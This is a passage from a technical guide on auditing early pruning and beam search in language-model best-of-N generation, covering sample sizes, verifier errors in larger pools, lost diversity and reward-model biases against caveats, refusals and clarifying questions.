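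A second, independent set of ratings can correct this. The team finds the highest-rated candidate in one set and looks up its rating in the other. This second rating averages 1.66, which underestimates the ceiling, while 3.31 overestimates it. In the normal model, if the two sets are equally reliable, the square root of the two figures' product gives the correct ceiling, 2.34.

### How many prompts to audit

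Replaying both methods on the same candidates makes the audit much more precise. In the 64-to-16 example, with a correlation of 0.6 between early and final scores, the staged system and full best-of-64 return the same response on 81% of prompts. The loss on those prompts is exactly zero, so judges don't need to rate them. If the final score has a validity of 0.5 and the early score adds nothing to it, the expected loss in true quality is about 0.035 standard deviations. Measuring that loss with a standard error half its size takes about 1,000 prompts, of which only 190 need ratings, two responses each. If rating errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, it takes about 2,200 prompts.

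If four-fifths of the variance in quality lies between prompts, as in Landesberg's data, testing the two methods on separate prompts would take over 30,000 prompts per method to reach the same precision.

Measuring recovery takes more ratings per prompt than measuring the loss, because every candidate has to be rated to find the truly best one. With all four responses to about 500 prompts labelled, Landesberg's 95% interval for recovery ran from 17% to 29%. A team could measure the loss on a large sample and recovery on a smaller one, or measure recovery only where it can check answers automatically.

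The team should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. It draws prompts at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, keeping all the candidates for each prompt together. It then recalculates every measure and repeats the process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its confidence interval. Resampling individual responses would treat 64 answers to one hard prompt as 64 independent pieces of evidence. If the team has used human labels to correct a judge, Fiedler recommends resampling those labels too, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

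Existing audits are often too small to show whether early pruning lowers the quality of final responses. In the logic test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, early pruning was correct on 45.6% of questions, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing one. The 95% interval for this five-point gain ran from −2 to +12. In the image study, people judged whether 553 images from each method matched their prompts. Pruning beat best-of-4 at equal computation by 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 percentage points with three image models. If the two sets of judgements are treated as independent, each difference is about as large as its standard error or smaller. Still, all three differences favoured pruning, which is encouraging.

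When a team picks the best of several schedules, the winner tends to look better than it is because of luck. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove how large this bias can be. For 12 schedules with independent errors and a standard error of 0.03 each, it can be at most 0.07, twice the loss in the example above. In their tests, the bias was markedly smaller when every option was scored on the same items, as a replay does automatically.

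### Rare severe losses

The average loss can hide a few disastrous outputs. In the invented audit, if prompt D were left out, recovery would rise from 9% to 63% for the staged system and fall from 55% to 38% for full best-of-6. The staged system would then look like the better method, despite one serious fault, which is that it sometimes returns a harmful response after dropping every safe one.

An audit should therefore set a minimum acceptable quality in advance, such as "contains no dangerous instructions", and count how often each method's output falls below it. The most informative prompts are those where only one of the two methods, staged screening or full best-of-N, gives an acceptable output. A team that reports only the difference between the methods' failure counts could miss that the cut prevented ten harmful outputs and caused ten others.

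For each severe loss, the team should also check whether any acceptable candidate survived, because if none did, as on prompt D, improving the final score can't help. Qian and colleagues ran a similar test on their step-by-step searches. They counted a search as surviving if pruning left at least one workable option at every stage they inspected. On a number puzzle, 461 of 473 searches (97.5%) survived, with rates from 94% to 100% depending on the search method.

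When safe responses are common, a random cut rarely removes all of them. If half of 64 candidates are safe, keeping 16 at random would remove every safe one on about one prompt in 800,000. A severe loss on such a prompt therefore suggests that the early score ranks unsafe openings higher, perhaps because a refusal looks unhelpful in its first sentence. When safe responses are rare, even an uninformative score can remove them all by chance. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where severe pruning deleted finished correct answers mainly on hard problems.

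Estimating the rate of rare, severe losses takes a large sample. If an audit of 300 prompts finds no severe losses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no severe losses. A team can make better use of its budget by auditing a larger share of risky prompts, such as medical questions or requests close to a safety rule. It then has to weight each group by its share of real use to estimate the overall rate.

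## Telling when more candidates and more cuts make results worse

An audit tests one pool size and one schedule of cuts, but a team that likes the result may then start more candidates or cut more often. In the normal model, a larger pool always helps as long as the scores have some validity. In real systems, it may not. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found this by comparing a search that cuts candidates after every reasoning step with simply generating complete solutions.

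### A cut after every step

Their method, step-level beam search, is the ordinary beam search described earlier. After every step, a verifier (the usual name in this research for an early scorer) scores K partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b. It then extends each of these with K/b different next steps, which brings the pool back to K, and repeats the process until all b solutions are complete.

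In the main experiments, K was eight times b, so a search with 64 candidates kept 8 after each step. A ten-step solution had to pass about ten cuts.

Yu and colleagues tried two kinds of verifier. An outcome value model, trained on complete solutions marked right or wrong, estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on labels from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset. They found errors and missing labels in it, which they suspect made their process reward models worse.

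Yu and colleagues generated the solutions with two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). In two further tests, they trained DeepSeekMath and its verifiers without the Level 4 or Level 5 problems, then tested them on those problems. They compared search with repeated sampling, which generates b complete solutions independently. They ran each experiment three times and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct.

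When each method returned one solution, search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with process reward models led by over 20 percentage points at one solution, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with outcome value models at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows search's lead in coverage over repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

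| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

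Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a team would most want it to help. It still solved more problems as b grew, but the number rose more slowly than with repeated sampling. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues kept b at 8 and increased only the number of candidates competing for the 8 places. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

### Whether the verifier was to blame

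To find out where searches went wrong, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used an outcome value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They finished every partial solution 4 more times for GSM8K and 16 more times for MATH, and called it valid if any of these continuations reached the correct answer. A selection error occurred when the pool contained a valid candidate but the search kept no valid ones. Selection errors accounted for 77% to 89% of failed searches. In the rest, the language model had failed to produce a valid candidate at some step.

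These percentages probably overstate how many errors the verifier causes. Suppose all 64 candidates are equally poor, and each continuation has a 1% chance of reaching the correct answer. Sampling 16 continuations from each would label about 15% of the candidates valid by luck. No verifier could tell these from the others, so 28% of the time the eight survivors would include none of them. The method would then record a selection error, although the cut had lost nothing. Yu and colleagues found that selection errors were most common when valid candidates were rare, which is when the verifier's task is hardest but also when this labelling problem is worst.

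Their test of the first cut alone is more convincing. They increased the pool to as many as 256 candidates while keeping the number of survivors fixed. As the pool grew, it contained a valid candidate on more problems, but the share of problems on which one survived the cut rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. A random cut would have kept this share constant, because eight candidates drawn at random from 256 are no better or worse than eight drawn from 64. Where the share fell, choosing more strictly by the verifier's score must have made the survivors worse or less varied.

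### Coverage and the answer a user sees

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one solution is correct, no matter how many others are wrong. Suppose a search returns 32 near-copies of a solution that is correct on 60% of problems. Its coverage and the accuracy of any one solution are both 60%. Independent sampling might include a correct solution on 85% of problems even though only 30% of its solutions are correct. A programmer who can test all 32 would prefer the independent samples, while a user who receives one unchecked answer might be better off with the search. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit on single-answer accuracy, except in fields such as theorem proving where a program can pick out the correct solution.

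The comparison also matched the number of finished solutions, not the computation. To return 32 solutions, the search writes 256 versions of each step, about eight times as much text as 32 independent solutions. Its coverage at 32 solutions is poor despite this extra computation. Its lead at one solution is also less impressive, because repeated sampling could have produced eight solutions with the same computation.

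Studies that measured the single returned answer found a smaller problem. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7B mathematics model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% correct. Two versions of beam search with four survivors scored 71.8% and 71.9%, not significantly different from best-of-8, but generated considerably more text. A search that kept only one partial solution scored 71.6% when it chose from 6 options per step and 71.2% with 20. The correlation between the reward model's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

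*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) tested two small language models on four sets of problems. With 16 solutions in parallel, beam search was less accurate than best-of-N in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, and more accurate in one. With 64, it was more accurate in four and less accurate in three. Beam search's accuracy rose in all eight combinations when the number of solutions went from 16 to 64. These results run opposite to the trend in coverage that Yu and colleagues found. However, two of the four problem sets had only 30 problems each, so several of the differences amount to one or two answers.

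It is therefore uncertain whether a larger search makes a single answer worse. There is stronger support for the conclusion that cutting candidates after every step often uses more compute than best-of-N without giving a better answer.

### How losses build up over several cuts

The 64-to-16 calculation and the error bound for early rejection both covered a single cut. With several cuts, the result depends on whether the verifier makes new errors at each cut or repeats the same ones.

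Suppose each cut has a 10% chance of dropping a given correct candidate. If the errors are independent, the candidate survives m cuts with probability 0.9^m. Suppose instead that on one prompt in ten, the verifier gives low scores at every cut to the only approach that works, and that it never does so on the other nine. The first cut still drops the candidate 10% of the time, but later cuts don't reduce its chance of survival any further.

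| Number of cuts | Independent errors, one correct candidate | Independent errors, at least one of four survives | Repeated errors, one or four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | over 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 40% | 90% |

Fewer cuts and more correct candidates both help when the verifier's errors are independent, but neither helps when the same error repeats, because all four correct candidates use the approach that the verifier underrates. A team can tell which pattern it has by finishing every candidate in a pool and recording how many correct ones are lost at each cut. A steady loss at every cut suggests independent errors, while a large loss at the first cut and almost none later suggests a repeated error. Ordinary early screening will usually fall between the two, because each later score includes the opening that was already scored.

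Joo and Klabjan prove a version of what the first column describes, for a search that keeps one candidate and has independent random errors in its scores. The chance of staying on a workable path is at most the product of the chances at each step, so a small risk per step becomes a large one in a long solution. Keeping more candidates reduces the risk, because the search then loses the path only if enough flawed candidates outscore all the workable ones to fill every place.

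A small bias in a constant direction can also build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that should contain two symbols, a and b, equally often. If the verifier rates every opening that ends in a 10% too high, a system that samples in proportion to those ratings will choose a 52.4% of the time. After 1,000 symbols it will have written about 524 a's, while the correct number would typically be between about 484 and 516. The paper's remedy is backtracking, in which the system sometimes erases recent text and tries again, so it can use later scores to correct earlier mistakes.

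### Survivors from the same ancestor

Beam search replaces the candidates it drops with new continuations of the survivors, so its pool can fill up with closely related candidates. Suppose a search keeps 8 of 64 candidates at each cut and continues each survivor in 8 ways. Each candidate then shares a parent with 7 of the other 63, so even if the search chose survivors at random, two of them would have the same parent one time in nine. After t more cuts, the chance that two survivors trace back to different first steps is (8/9)^t, which is 31% after ten cuts and 9% after twenty. Keeping 32 of 256 would slow this loss, with 57% of pairs still having different first steps after twenty cuts.

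Selecting candidates by score usually makes the survivors share an ancestor sooner. Candidates with a common ancestor share most of their text, so an error that raises one candidate's score tends to raise the others' scores too. Yu and colleagues didn't measure ancestry, but shared ancestry could explain why returning more solutions added so little coverage. Systems that only drop candidates don't have this problem, because every survivor began separately.

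Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied particle filtering, which draws survivors at random, favoring higher-scoring candidates, and can copy the same candidate several times. They found that a process reward model scored partial solutions much higher than their real chance of success justified, and that a few candidates soon took nearly all the places. They measure variety by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities. The same formula can measure variety of ancestry, using each first step's share of the survivors. If five of eight survivors come from one first step and the other three from three different ones, the effective number of ancestors is 1/(0.625² + 3 × 0.125²), or about 2.3.

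### Lucky scores in a large pool

A larger pool also contains more bad candidates whose scores are too high. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model a pool with one good candidate and n − 1 equally bad ones. The good candidate's expected score is higher by Δ, and every score has random noise of size σ. The highest of the bad scores rises with n, and they calculate that it overtakes the good candidate's expected score at about

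n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The largest useful pool is between 2 and 3 candidates when the gap equals the noise, and 16 when the gap is 2.33 times the noise.

The formula roughly indicates how far to trust the top score, but not where search begins to do harm. With a gap equal to the noise and 16 candidates, the good candidate has the highest score about 26% of the time. Choosing at random would find it 6% of the time, so the score still helps far beyond the formula's supposed limit. Selection can do worse than chance only if the statistical model leaves something out, such as a score that is higher on average for wrong answers, or occasional errors much larger than normal noise would produce.

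Rare large scoring errors are especially damaging when the system also branches. Suppose the system keeps the eight highest-scoring first steps, and 1% of first steps contain a flaw that makes the verifier score them far too high. A pool of 8 will usually contain no flawed steps, while a pool of 256 will contain two or three on average, and these will take two or three of the eight places. Each survivor then gets 32 continuations, so about 80 flawed candidates compete at the next cut. If the verifier still scores them too high, they can take all eight places.

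### Ways to reduce the damage

Yu and colleagues tried two changes. One was to draw survivors at random, favoring higher scores. Raising a setting called temperature weakens that preference. The other was to finish each candidate once, score the result with the same verifier and use that score instead of the early one. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of cuts that a valid candidate survived.

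| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Finish each candidate once | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The verifier's scores estimate probabilities, so they should lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, the highest possible score would then make a candidate only about 11% more likely to survive than the lowest. This almost random cut kept a valid candidate more often than the verifier did. The verifier may have been nearly useless at these cuts. But the measure requires only one valid survivor, which also favours a random draw because it spreads its choices more widely. Yu and colleagues tested both changes only at individual cuts, so their effect on the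 final answers is unknown.

Finishing every candidate also takes much more computation. A ten-step search with 64 candidates otherwise writes as much text as 64 complete solutions, and finishing every candidate would add the equivalent of 288 more.

Joo and Klabjan instead choose survivors that have high scores but differ from one another. They subtract a penalty from the survivors' total score. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of all pairwise similarities, so two identical candidates receive a penalty about 1.4 times as large as two unrelated ones. Calculating it adds almost nothing to the running time. The method raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 70.2%, and across GSM8K and MATH-500 the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 points. Their headline improvement of 17% to 35% is relative and comes mostly from contest problems, of which the models solved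 very few.

Another approach is to make the early cuts depend less on the score. Giannone and colleagues did this during the first half of each solution whenever the effective sample size fell to half the pool or less. With a 7B model, average accuracy rose from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 AIME problems but fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 problems.

A simulation in *EviTrack* (Haq, 2026) suggests comparing candidates only with others that continue the same line. The task was to track a hidden object that settles in one of two places, when early observations can't show which. The scores came from the exact equations behind the simulation, so they contained no error. Frequent cuts across the whole pool still removed the right explanation before the evidence for it arrived, and results improved steadily as these cuts became rarer. The best version made no cuts across the pool and kept 32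 lines throughout, choosing the better of two continuations within each line at every step. After the evidence arrived, it put 98.7% of its confidence in the right place, compared with 91.2% for a method without any selection. A branching language model system could do the same by comparing each partial response's continuations only with one another until late in the response.

### Whether better verifiers remove the problem

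Experiments from 2026 suggest that a better verifier helps a great deal. Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search on 5,975 questions with two early scores, using three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With perplexity as the score, keeping four of 16 candidates lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral compared with no selection, and left Qwen unchanged. With a process reward model, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. They did not test more than four survivors or compare the results with best-of-N using equal compute.

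How the verifier is trained also affects the results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept four unfinished responses and gave each 4, 8 or 12 continuations. With 12 continuations, its own verifier was 4.9 points more accurate than an outcome value model on each of two mathematics tests. A process reward model trained on estimated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more as the number of continuations changed.

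There is also a good theoretical reason to keep trying. If a solution needs 20 steps and the language model gets each one right half the time, only about one complete solution in a million will be correct, so independent sampling would need about a million attempts. A search with a reliable verifier needs only a few options per step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar advantage for a search scored by the language model's own probabilities, provided that the search first removes continuations the model rarely produces. Without that filter, rare continuations can crowd out the right one. In the paper's worst case, the right token has a 2% chance at each step, and a search that draws 156 samples per partial solution still loses the correct response at least half the time. The guarantee assumes that the correct partial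 solution is always more probable than any other of the same length, which often won't be true on hard problems.

None of the 2026 experiments with process reward models described here used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, and none repeated Yu and colleagues' coverage test with a stronger model. The size of the problem in today's largest systems is unknown.

### Signs to look for

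A team can look for these signs in its own system:

- **The final score keeps rising as the pool grows, but true quality doesn't.** Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that a single sample got right and a wider search got wrong, and the wrong answers consistently had better scores. That alone proves little, because a wider search tends to find higher scores even when it is right. The average true quality at each pool size is the real test.
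- **A random cut does as well as the scored one.** Adding noise to the scores is a similar test. In one experiment by Joo and Klabjan, a little noise raised beam search from 71% to 73% on 100 problems, which could be chance, but larger amounts lowered accuracy, so the scores did contain useful information.
- **Many candidates change sides when the system scores them again a few tokens later.** Dalal and colleagues look instead at the gap between the two highest scores, which was below 0.1 in 44% of their perplexity-based selections. For a cut from 64 to 16, the gap that matters is between the 16th and 17th, and in a large pool it will nearly always be small.
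- **The survivors have few ancestors.** An effective number of two or three in a pool of eight means that the system is mostly exploring variations of the same attempts.
- **Rejected candidates succeed as often as survivors.** The team should finish several continuations from each group and compare average success rates. Asking only whether any continuation succeeded would bring back the labelling problem in the study by Yu and colleagues.
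- **The system falls further behind best-of-N on harder prompts.** The comparison should use the same number of generated tokens.

To find the cause, the team should change the pool size and the number of cuts separately, using the same prompts throughout and enough of them to measure the difference in accuracy precisely. If exactly one of the two versions being compared is correct on 15% of prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 prompts.

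The language model's prompt must also stay the same. In one test from *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a tree search with GPT-4o-mini seemed to produce better candidates than independent sampling. When independent sampling used the tree search's prompt, it did just as well.

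## Finding out which kinds of response are removed

Discarding some unfinished responses after every step can leave a pool filled with variations of one attempt, and discarding them even once can change the mix of responses. For example, it may remove most responses that open with a caveat or ask the user a question before answering. Measurements of average quality can miss this change, because replacing a good response with an equally good one of another kind doesn't affect the average.

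### How a gap in early scores changes the mix

Suppose a fifth of the candidates for a prompt start slowly, perhaps by restating the problem. Their early scores average half a standard deviation below the others', but their finished responses are just as good. If screening keeps the quarter of all candidates with the highest early scores, about 14% of the slow starters remain, compared with 28% of the rest. The slow starters' share of the pool falls from 20% to 11%.

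If early and final scores correlate at 0.6 within each kind, the early score's bias against slow starters lowers the survivors' average final score by only 0.01 standard deviations. The bias matters more on prompts where the best of 64 candidates is a slow starter. That candidate survives about 65% of the time, compared with 83% when the best candidate is of the other kind. Slow starters provide about 16% of the final outputs instead of 20%. Their share of the survivors is even lower, at 11%, but the few that survive are unusually good and so are chosen more often.

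An auditor who sees only the survivors can't tell that the 11% used to be 20%. The gap in early scores has also shrunk from 0.50 to 0.11, since every survivor scored above the same cutoff. The surviving slow starters have final scores 0.23 higher than the other survivors because they had to be better to get through, but the auditor might conclude that the system favours them.

### Adverse impact in staged hiring

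Hiring researchers call unequal pass rates between groups adverse impact. They usually measure it by dividing the lower rate by the higher, and US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of it. The slow starters' ratio is 0.5. A style of response isn't owed a fair chance the way a job applicant is, but some users may need the kind of response that the cut removes.

De Corte and colleagues calculated these ratios for the three-stage hiring example described earlier. The table compares Black applicants' pass rates with White applicants'.

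| Stage | Share of entrants who pass | Ratio at this stage | Ratio over all stages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background questionnaire | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cognitive ability and conscientiousness tests | 50% | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Structured interview | 33% | 0.93 | 0.32 |

An employer who audited only the interview would find a ratio of 0.93 and see little to worry about, although Black applicants were a third as likely as White applicants to get a job. The interview looks nearly neutral because the earlier stages had already removed most of the people it would have affected. The two groups' interview scores differed by 0.23 standard deviations among all applicants, but by 0.06 among those who reached the interview. If the interview had come first and passed a third of the applicants, its ratio in the same model would have been about 0.77.

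This work extended a 2001 simulation by Roth, Bobko, Switzer and Dean, who found that selecting on one test can hide 30% to 70% of the group difference on a second. This is another result of range restriction. The effect was that large when the first cutoff was strict, the groups differed a lot on the first test, and the two tests correlated above 0.30. A staged system could easily meet all three conditions, so a team can't use only the responses that survive screening to judge whether its final score favours one kind of response.

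Selection can also reverse a difference between groups. Black applicants began 0.09 standard deviations below White applicants on conscientiousness, but after the second stage the remaining Black applicants were 0.28 above the remaining White applicants. That stage used a weighted sum of cognitive and conscientiousness scores, so applicants with lower cognitive scores needed higher conscientiousness scores to pass.

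De Corte and colleagues' comparison of procedures shows that the mix can change substantially while average quality stays almost the same. One procedure passed 50% of entrants on the cognitive test, 60% on the conscientiousness test and 67% on the interview, giving a ratio of 0.33 and an average job performance of 0.520. Swapping the pass rates for the cognitive test and the interview raised the ratio to 0.43 and lowered average performance only to 0.506.

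Order had a smaller effect. When each of two stages passed 45% of entrants, the ratio was 0.31 with the cognitive test first and 0.27 with the interview first. This is surprising, because the cognitive test had a much larger group difference and many employers would save it for last. The ratio was higher with the cognitive test first because that order cut the group difference on the interview from 0.23 to 0.06, while starting with the interview cut the difference on the cognitive test only from 1.00 to 0.96. The advantage of starting with the cognitive test disappeared when the two tests were uncorrelated.

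### Direct evidence on variety and early mistakes

No published study appears to compare how often different kinds of text response pass early screening. The closest evidence is about lost variety and responses that correct an early mistake.

*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (Zhan, Liu and Gao, 2026) measured variety in the responses of a diffusion language model, which starts with a fully masked response and fills in words in any order. For each school mathematics problem, the system started eight candidates. Halfway through, it kept the one with the highest process reward and continued it in eight ways. The eight results contained 1.75 different answers on average, compared with 4.31 for eight independent responses. Most of the lost answers must have been wrong, since each problem has only one right answer. But the share of problems with at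 least one correct answer also fell, from 81% to 67%. The process reward explains only part of the lost variety, because continuing one candidate eight times would reduce variety however the system chose it.

In a separate replay of saved candidates, Zhan and colleagues found that in 46% of cases, keeping only the top candidate at the earliest saved point removed every candidate that led to a correct answer. The figure was 37% at the middle point and 20% at the final one. Keeping four candidates reduced the middle and final figures to 10% and 6%, which supports removing candidates later and keeping more of them.

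Drawing survivors at random in proportion to their scores brought the average back to 3.95 different answers and the share of problems with a correct one to 78%. The accuracy of the output hardly changed, at 65.5% compared with 65.2%, because the same process reward model was used to select the final response and often selected a bad one. A model trained on finished solutions reached 75.1% when used to select among eight independent responses. Restoring variety therefore helps the user only if the final scoring ranks the restored good responses above the bad ones.

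Responses that begin with a mistake are harder to judge, because dropping them is often right. Bi and colleagues argue that a model which starts badly struggles to correct itself, so early pruning mostly removes responses that would have failed anyway. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a correct line of reasoning with the answer changed by 1 or 10. The error greatly reduced accuracy, but the models still recovered in many cases. A 7B DeepSeek model reached the right answer 28.5% of the time with the error and 94.8% without it. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

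Recovery may also become more common as models improve. Liao and colleagues had models answer 53 hard questions by continuing from a faulty opening written by the 7B model. Most lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with starting from scratch, but the largest, Qwen3 235B, lost nothing.

Suppose half of all responses have an error in their opening, and 30% of those still end up correct, compared with 70% of the rest. Removing every response with a flawed opening would raise accuracy from 50% to 70%. It would also remove 30% of the correct responses, including every one that corrected an error in its opening.

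Liao and colleagues also cut 64 solutions to 16 after 512 tokens. A vote among the remaining 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, but cutting after 256 tokens made the vote less accurate. We can't tell from these results how many of the removed solutions would have recovered from a poor start, because a vote can reach the right answer without them.

Some process reward models may give these solutions especially low scores. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), the usual labelling method for training data finds the first mistake and ignores any later correction. A model trained on such labels might keep giving low scores after the mistake has been corrected, though applying this to an early cut is an inference.

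### What reward-model biases suggest

For other kinds of response, the best available evidence is how reward models and language model judges score finished text. Applying this evidence to unfinished responses is again an inference, but several of the biases in these scores concern features that appear in the first sentence.

**Caveats.** *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The effect could be larger in early screening, because an unfinished response may contain the caveat but not yet the answer.

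**Refusals.** *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of responses on which human annotators disagreed. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, a language model judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both refused, a plain statement of inability lost 71% of the time, while a refusal that suggested a solution or professional help usually won. Refusals often say first that the model can't help and offer alternatives later, so early screening could remove them before they reach the part that judges prefer.

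**Clarifying questions.** On ambiguous prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge gave responses asking for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several possible meanings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that clarifying questions are rare, and screening can easily remove every example of a rare kind of response. If three of 64 candidates ask a question, a random cut to 16 removes all three on about 42% of prompts. If the early score halves each one's chance of passing, this rises to about 67%.

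**Disagreeing with the user.** Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer. The five models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. A response that corrects the user often does so in its opening, which an early score would cover.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured structured responses in 89.5% of comparisons and longer ones in 60.1%. An early score can reflect structure because a heading or the start of a list may appear before the response is finished. The length bias varies by model, and Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them. Removing long responses may be harmless or even helpful. On one competition problem, Liang and colleagues found that incorrect solutions averaged 42,500 tokens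 and correct ones 35,300.

*Slim-SC* (2025) is a method that removes near-duplicate solutions. It waits before removing any because many solutions begin by restating the problem and defining variables, so they look alike before they take different approaches. This is a sensible reason to wait, but it concerns the similarity of solutions, not their reward.

**Unusual answers.** *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour responses a base model considers more likely, even between equally correct ones. Even a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers. Models' answers may already have little originality to lose. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time, and most of the 1,250 responses compared time to a river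 or a weaver. They also found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even though the responses were of similar overall quality.

A team's own early score may not share these biases. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models rank every possible one-token response to a prompt and found stark differences, even between models from the same developer. Replacing the early scorer could therefore change which responses a very early cut removes.

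### Comparing pass rates

The replay audit described earlier already finishes and scores every candidate, so the main extra work is classifying them.

1. Choose the kinds before looking at the results, and classify each finished response without seeing its scores. *Knowing but Not Showing* provides a ready-made prompt for a language model judge to identify refusals, clarifying questions and direct answers. It counts a response that both asks and answers as asking. People should check a sample of the judge's labels.
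2. At each cut, count how many candidates of each kind pass, and compare this with the number a random cut would pass on the same prompts. With 64 candidates, a random top-quarter cut would keep 3.2 slow starters on average, while the biased cut keeps about 1.8. Making the comparison prompt by prompt matters because refusals, for instance, are concentrated on a few prompts.
3. Compare candidates of equal true quality. If correct slow starters pass half as often as other correct candidates, the early score underrates them. If they pass equally often, the lower overall pass rate reflects lower quality and may need no correction.
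4. Repeat this for the final output. A kind can lose more of its share there, or regain some of it, depending on the final score.

The third step needs a measure of quality without the early score's bias. Clarifying questions are especially hard to judge, because their value depends on what happens after the user replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) has annotators answer the question and then check whether the model's next response matches what they meant. When a clarifying question and a direct answer work equally well, the method ranks the direct answer higher, which discourages needless questions.

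Estimating the pass rate for a rare kind of response requires a large sample. An audit of 300 prompts with 64 candidates each would contain about 190 responses of a kind that makes up 1% of the total. A measured pass rate of 14% would then have a 95% interval from about 9% to 19%, and the interval would be wider if most of those responses came from a few prompts.

### Changing the cut

The table shows how several remedies affect the slow starters, which make up 20% of the original pool. Full responses are 400 tokens long, and screening normally happens at 100 tokens.

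| Cut | Slow starters among survivors | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 16 of 64 | 11% | 11,200 |
| Keep the top 32 of 64 | 14% | 16,000 |
| Keep 16 at 200 tokens, if the gap in scores has halved | 15% | 16,000 |
| Keep 12 by score and 4 at random | 13% | 11,200 |
| Keep the top quarter of each kind | 20% | 11,200 |

Cutting later and keeping more candidates each take 43% more tokens here. Which is better depends on how quickly the gap closes, and the replay can measure that by scoring the same candidates at several points.

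Cutting within kinds restores the original mix without generating more text, and it changes average quality very little. It raises the survivors' average final score by about 0.01 standard deviations if the slow starters finish as good as the rest, and lowers it by about 0.01 if they finish 0.3 lower. However, the system has to recognise each kind from its opening, which is feasible for a caveat or a question but not for a mistake that the response will correct later. When a kind has only two or three candidates, the system also needs a rule such as always keeping at least one.

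The original mix of responses is not always worth preserving. If most candidates refuse a harmless request, keeping the same share of refusals would preserve a fault. A team should screen each kind of response separately only when the audit shows that the kinds are about equally good, or when it has another reason to keep an option available.

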